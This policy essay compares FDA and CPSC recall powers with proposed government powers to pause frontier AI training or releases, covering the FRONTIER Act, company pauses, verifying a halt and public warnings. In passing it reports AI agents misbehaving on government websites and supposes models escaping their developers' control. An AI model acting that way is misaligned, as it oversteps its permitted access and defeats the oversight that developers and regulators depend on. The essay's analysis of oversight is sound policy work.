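The FDA usually asks for a recall after people have fallen ill or a laboratory has found a pathogen. Officials worried about an AI catastrophe would want to act before anyone was harmed and, for a training run, before the model existed. The developer could answer that the officials were guessing. In June, Anthropic undercut the government's case by showing that weaker models could match what Amazon had got from Fable 5.

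But regulators don't always wait for injuries. The FDA had not linked Triangle's kratom to any patient when it issued its only food recall order, and the CPSC can act on a danger that is severe but rare. AI developers also generate evidence against their own products, as OpenAI did when it warned about Astra's hacking ability.

Dirty premises may be a better parallel than contaminated food. They can make food legally adulterated even without a positive test, and an AI law could treat a poorly isolated training environment the same way. It is much easier for inspectors to check whether a model in training can reach the internet than to estimate its chance of killing 50 people. OpenAI's September pause was over roughly this kind of fault, which took the company four weeks to fix.

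Under the FRONTIER Act, a model that escaped its developer's control would trigger a report, but not an order unless the Secretary also found an imminent catastrophe. The FDA's harm test for food is much easier to meet, because *Salmonella* in one ready-to-eat product can be enough.

### A few large companies

Frontier developers are easy to contact. In June, senior officials could reach Amodei the same day, whereas the CPSC often gets no answer from the sellers it warns about. The largest US developers also have assets and staff that a court can reach, so an order against them could be enforced.

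The size of the AI companies makes other parts of a negotiation harder. They can afford years in court, as Amazon could, and because there are so few of them, any concession would become a precedent for the next model. They also help to write the rules. Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was already winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow it. Amodei may well be sincere, but a regulator would still have to ask whether a company's preferred rule helps its position in the market.

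A small agency could lose its influence over a release by failing to finish an evaluation in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed framework that would require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not have blocked a model, and developers could have released one if the evaluation overran its deadline. The institute pointed out that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staffing. Leachco's case ended partly because the CPSC had taken so long over it, and a deadline of this kind would make that reward for delay part of the rules.

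### Rivals who keep going

A dairy that recalls its cheese loses some sales to competitors but can usually return with much the same product, whereas an AI developer that stops training may find that its rivals have moved a generation ahead. Lotz reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had already resumed training when Anthropic announced its delay, so Anthropic was giving its main rival at least a month to get ahead.

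The strongest reason to doubt that companies would agree to long pauses one at a time is that a pause may help the least responsible developers, who are the most likely to ignore it. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* set off a long argument over this claim. One participant added that progress may partly catch up after a pause ends, so powerful AI would arrive later, but people would have less time to deal with its most dangerous stage.

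If a halt bound every large US developer, none of them would lose ground to the others by pausing. A developer may therefore prefer a compulsory rule to a voluntary one. Companies facing recalls rarely have this preference. Raw Farm, for example, never asked the FDA to recall all producers' cheddar. Government involvement could also solve a legal problem, because rivals that privately agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

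The rule would not cover foreign developers. Trump gave America's lead over China as his reason for not slowing down, and Amodei also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Amodei proposes combining export controls on chips with talks between the American and Chinese governments. Mowshowitz (2026) is otherwise critical of Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That argument supports a pause of weeks or months better than an indefinite one.

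### Checking that a company has stopped

Customers notice within minutes when a model goes offline. A recall is harder to check, but inspectors can visit shops and look for the product.

Nobody can check a training halt the way they can check a recall. Heavy electricity use wouldn't prove that a company was still training, because a data centre that answers customers' requests also uses a great deal. The company could also dispute what counts as training. Anthropic delayed pre-training, which would leave it free to improve existing models with the shorter training methods that come after it. OpenAI paused its "latest" models, and outsiders had no obvious way to tell which ones those were.

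The best reply is to put inspectors inside the companies. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls employee-like access, according to Johnson. METR and SecureBio are non-profits that test AI for dangerous abilities, and Accenture is a consulting firm. Their staff could probably tell whether a big training run had started. But they work there at Anthropic's invitation and it can ask them to leave, so they are in a weaker position than the Department of Agriculture's inspectors, without whom a meat plant can't operate. Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators, and that requirement would partly answer this objection.

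### Whether a public warning would hurt

The CPSC's warning worked on Peloton because its customers feared for their own children. Most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm are not its customers. A business that uses a model to write software has little reason to give it up because a stranger might use it to attack a hospital.

A warning from officials that a model is alarmingly powerful could even help its developer by advertising the model. When Anthropic warned about its first Mythos model in April, it also told buyers how capable the model was.

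Embarrassment seems to work better when it concerns carelessness. OpenAI paused hours after revealing that its agents had misbehaved on government websites. Investors, large customers and staff care whether a developer can control its own software. Amodei wrote that when new recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. So a warning that a developer can't contain its models would probably hurt the developer more than a warning that the models are dangerous.

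### The cost of a few weeks

nSpired took 165 days to recall its nut butter after the FDA found *Salmonella*. If officials spent as long negotiating over an AI model, the developer might have trained its successor by then. A model in use inside the company could meanwhile be speeding up that work, and if the dispute was about publishing weights, a single day's delay could make the matter irreversible.

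Rapid AI progress also strengthens the developer's bargaining position. An agency that fears harm during a delay has reason to accept a worse offer, so the faster AI advances, the more a developer gains by asking for another week. Congress dealt with this problem in food law by letting the FDA stop sales first and hear the company afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's provisional order would do much the same for AI.

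Acting quickly also has risks. In June, the government acted against Anthropic within hours, on evidence that outside specialists later thought weak. Brito's worry about mistaken threats in fast-changing industries applies here too. A short order with a prompt hearing limits the damage from a mistake. Mistakenly halting a training run for 45 days would be expensive, but the company could restart the run.

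### Three views of the power officials should have

Amodei and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a graduated power that starts with reports and audits and allows a temporary order if those fail. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid supports their case, since it needs believable sanctions between a telephone call and a ban. Bullock noted that some Trump administration officials had considered mandatory testing like the FDA's after months of dismissing concerns about AI's risks to national security. A limited power is therefore more likely to pass than an outright ban. Many people who would oppose stopping AI today might also accept a rule that stops it when a model shows a specified dangerous ability.

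The threshold is the weak point of this approach. If officials can act only against a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, they have only persuasion for smaller risks. A developer whose models keep escaping could file repeated reports without ever facing an order. A power to order shorter pauses at a lower threshold, such as a two-week halt for proven containment failures, would fill much of that gap.

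Supporters of an immediate, binding halt believe bargaining itself is too dangerous. Sanders's bill would make superintelligence illegal, leaving companies nothing to negotiate. Past recalls give this camp some good evidence, since companies that wanted to delay often could, and most of the products they had already sold stayed in people's homes. Mowshowitz, who would not necessarily support that bill, calls even Anthropic's standards of caution "woefully inadequate". If some mistakes with AI can't be undone, it makes little sense to wait for the kind of evidence that settles a dispute over a cheese recall.

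A permanent ban raises problems that a recall doesn't. Congress would have to define superintelligence before anyone had built it, and a developer might not know until training was over that its model met the definition. Halting now would also prevent safety researchers from studying more capable models. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats restraint as one of three things that safe development needs, along with progress on safety and better evaluation of risks. On that view, a halt is worth most when people use the time to improve the other two, and Sanders's supporters would reply that nobody will improve them at the present speed of development.

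Other critics worry about pressure that has no legal limits. Noah made this complaint about the FDA, and Jonathan Iwry made it about the "backdoor licensing regime" of June. They are right that a company can't appeal against pressure applied over the phone. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would help, because it would be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Officials would have to make a written finding and defend it.

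Officials could still telephone first, and a developer that knew about section 8 would have more reason to listen. They might also cite some other ground, as Lutnick did with a rule about foreign military intelligence. Congress could make such pressure easier to examine by requiring officials to report every request to pause a model, and the company's answer, within a few months. The FDA's annual reports omit recall requests, so the public has only Raw Farm's word for the threat it described in 2024.
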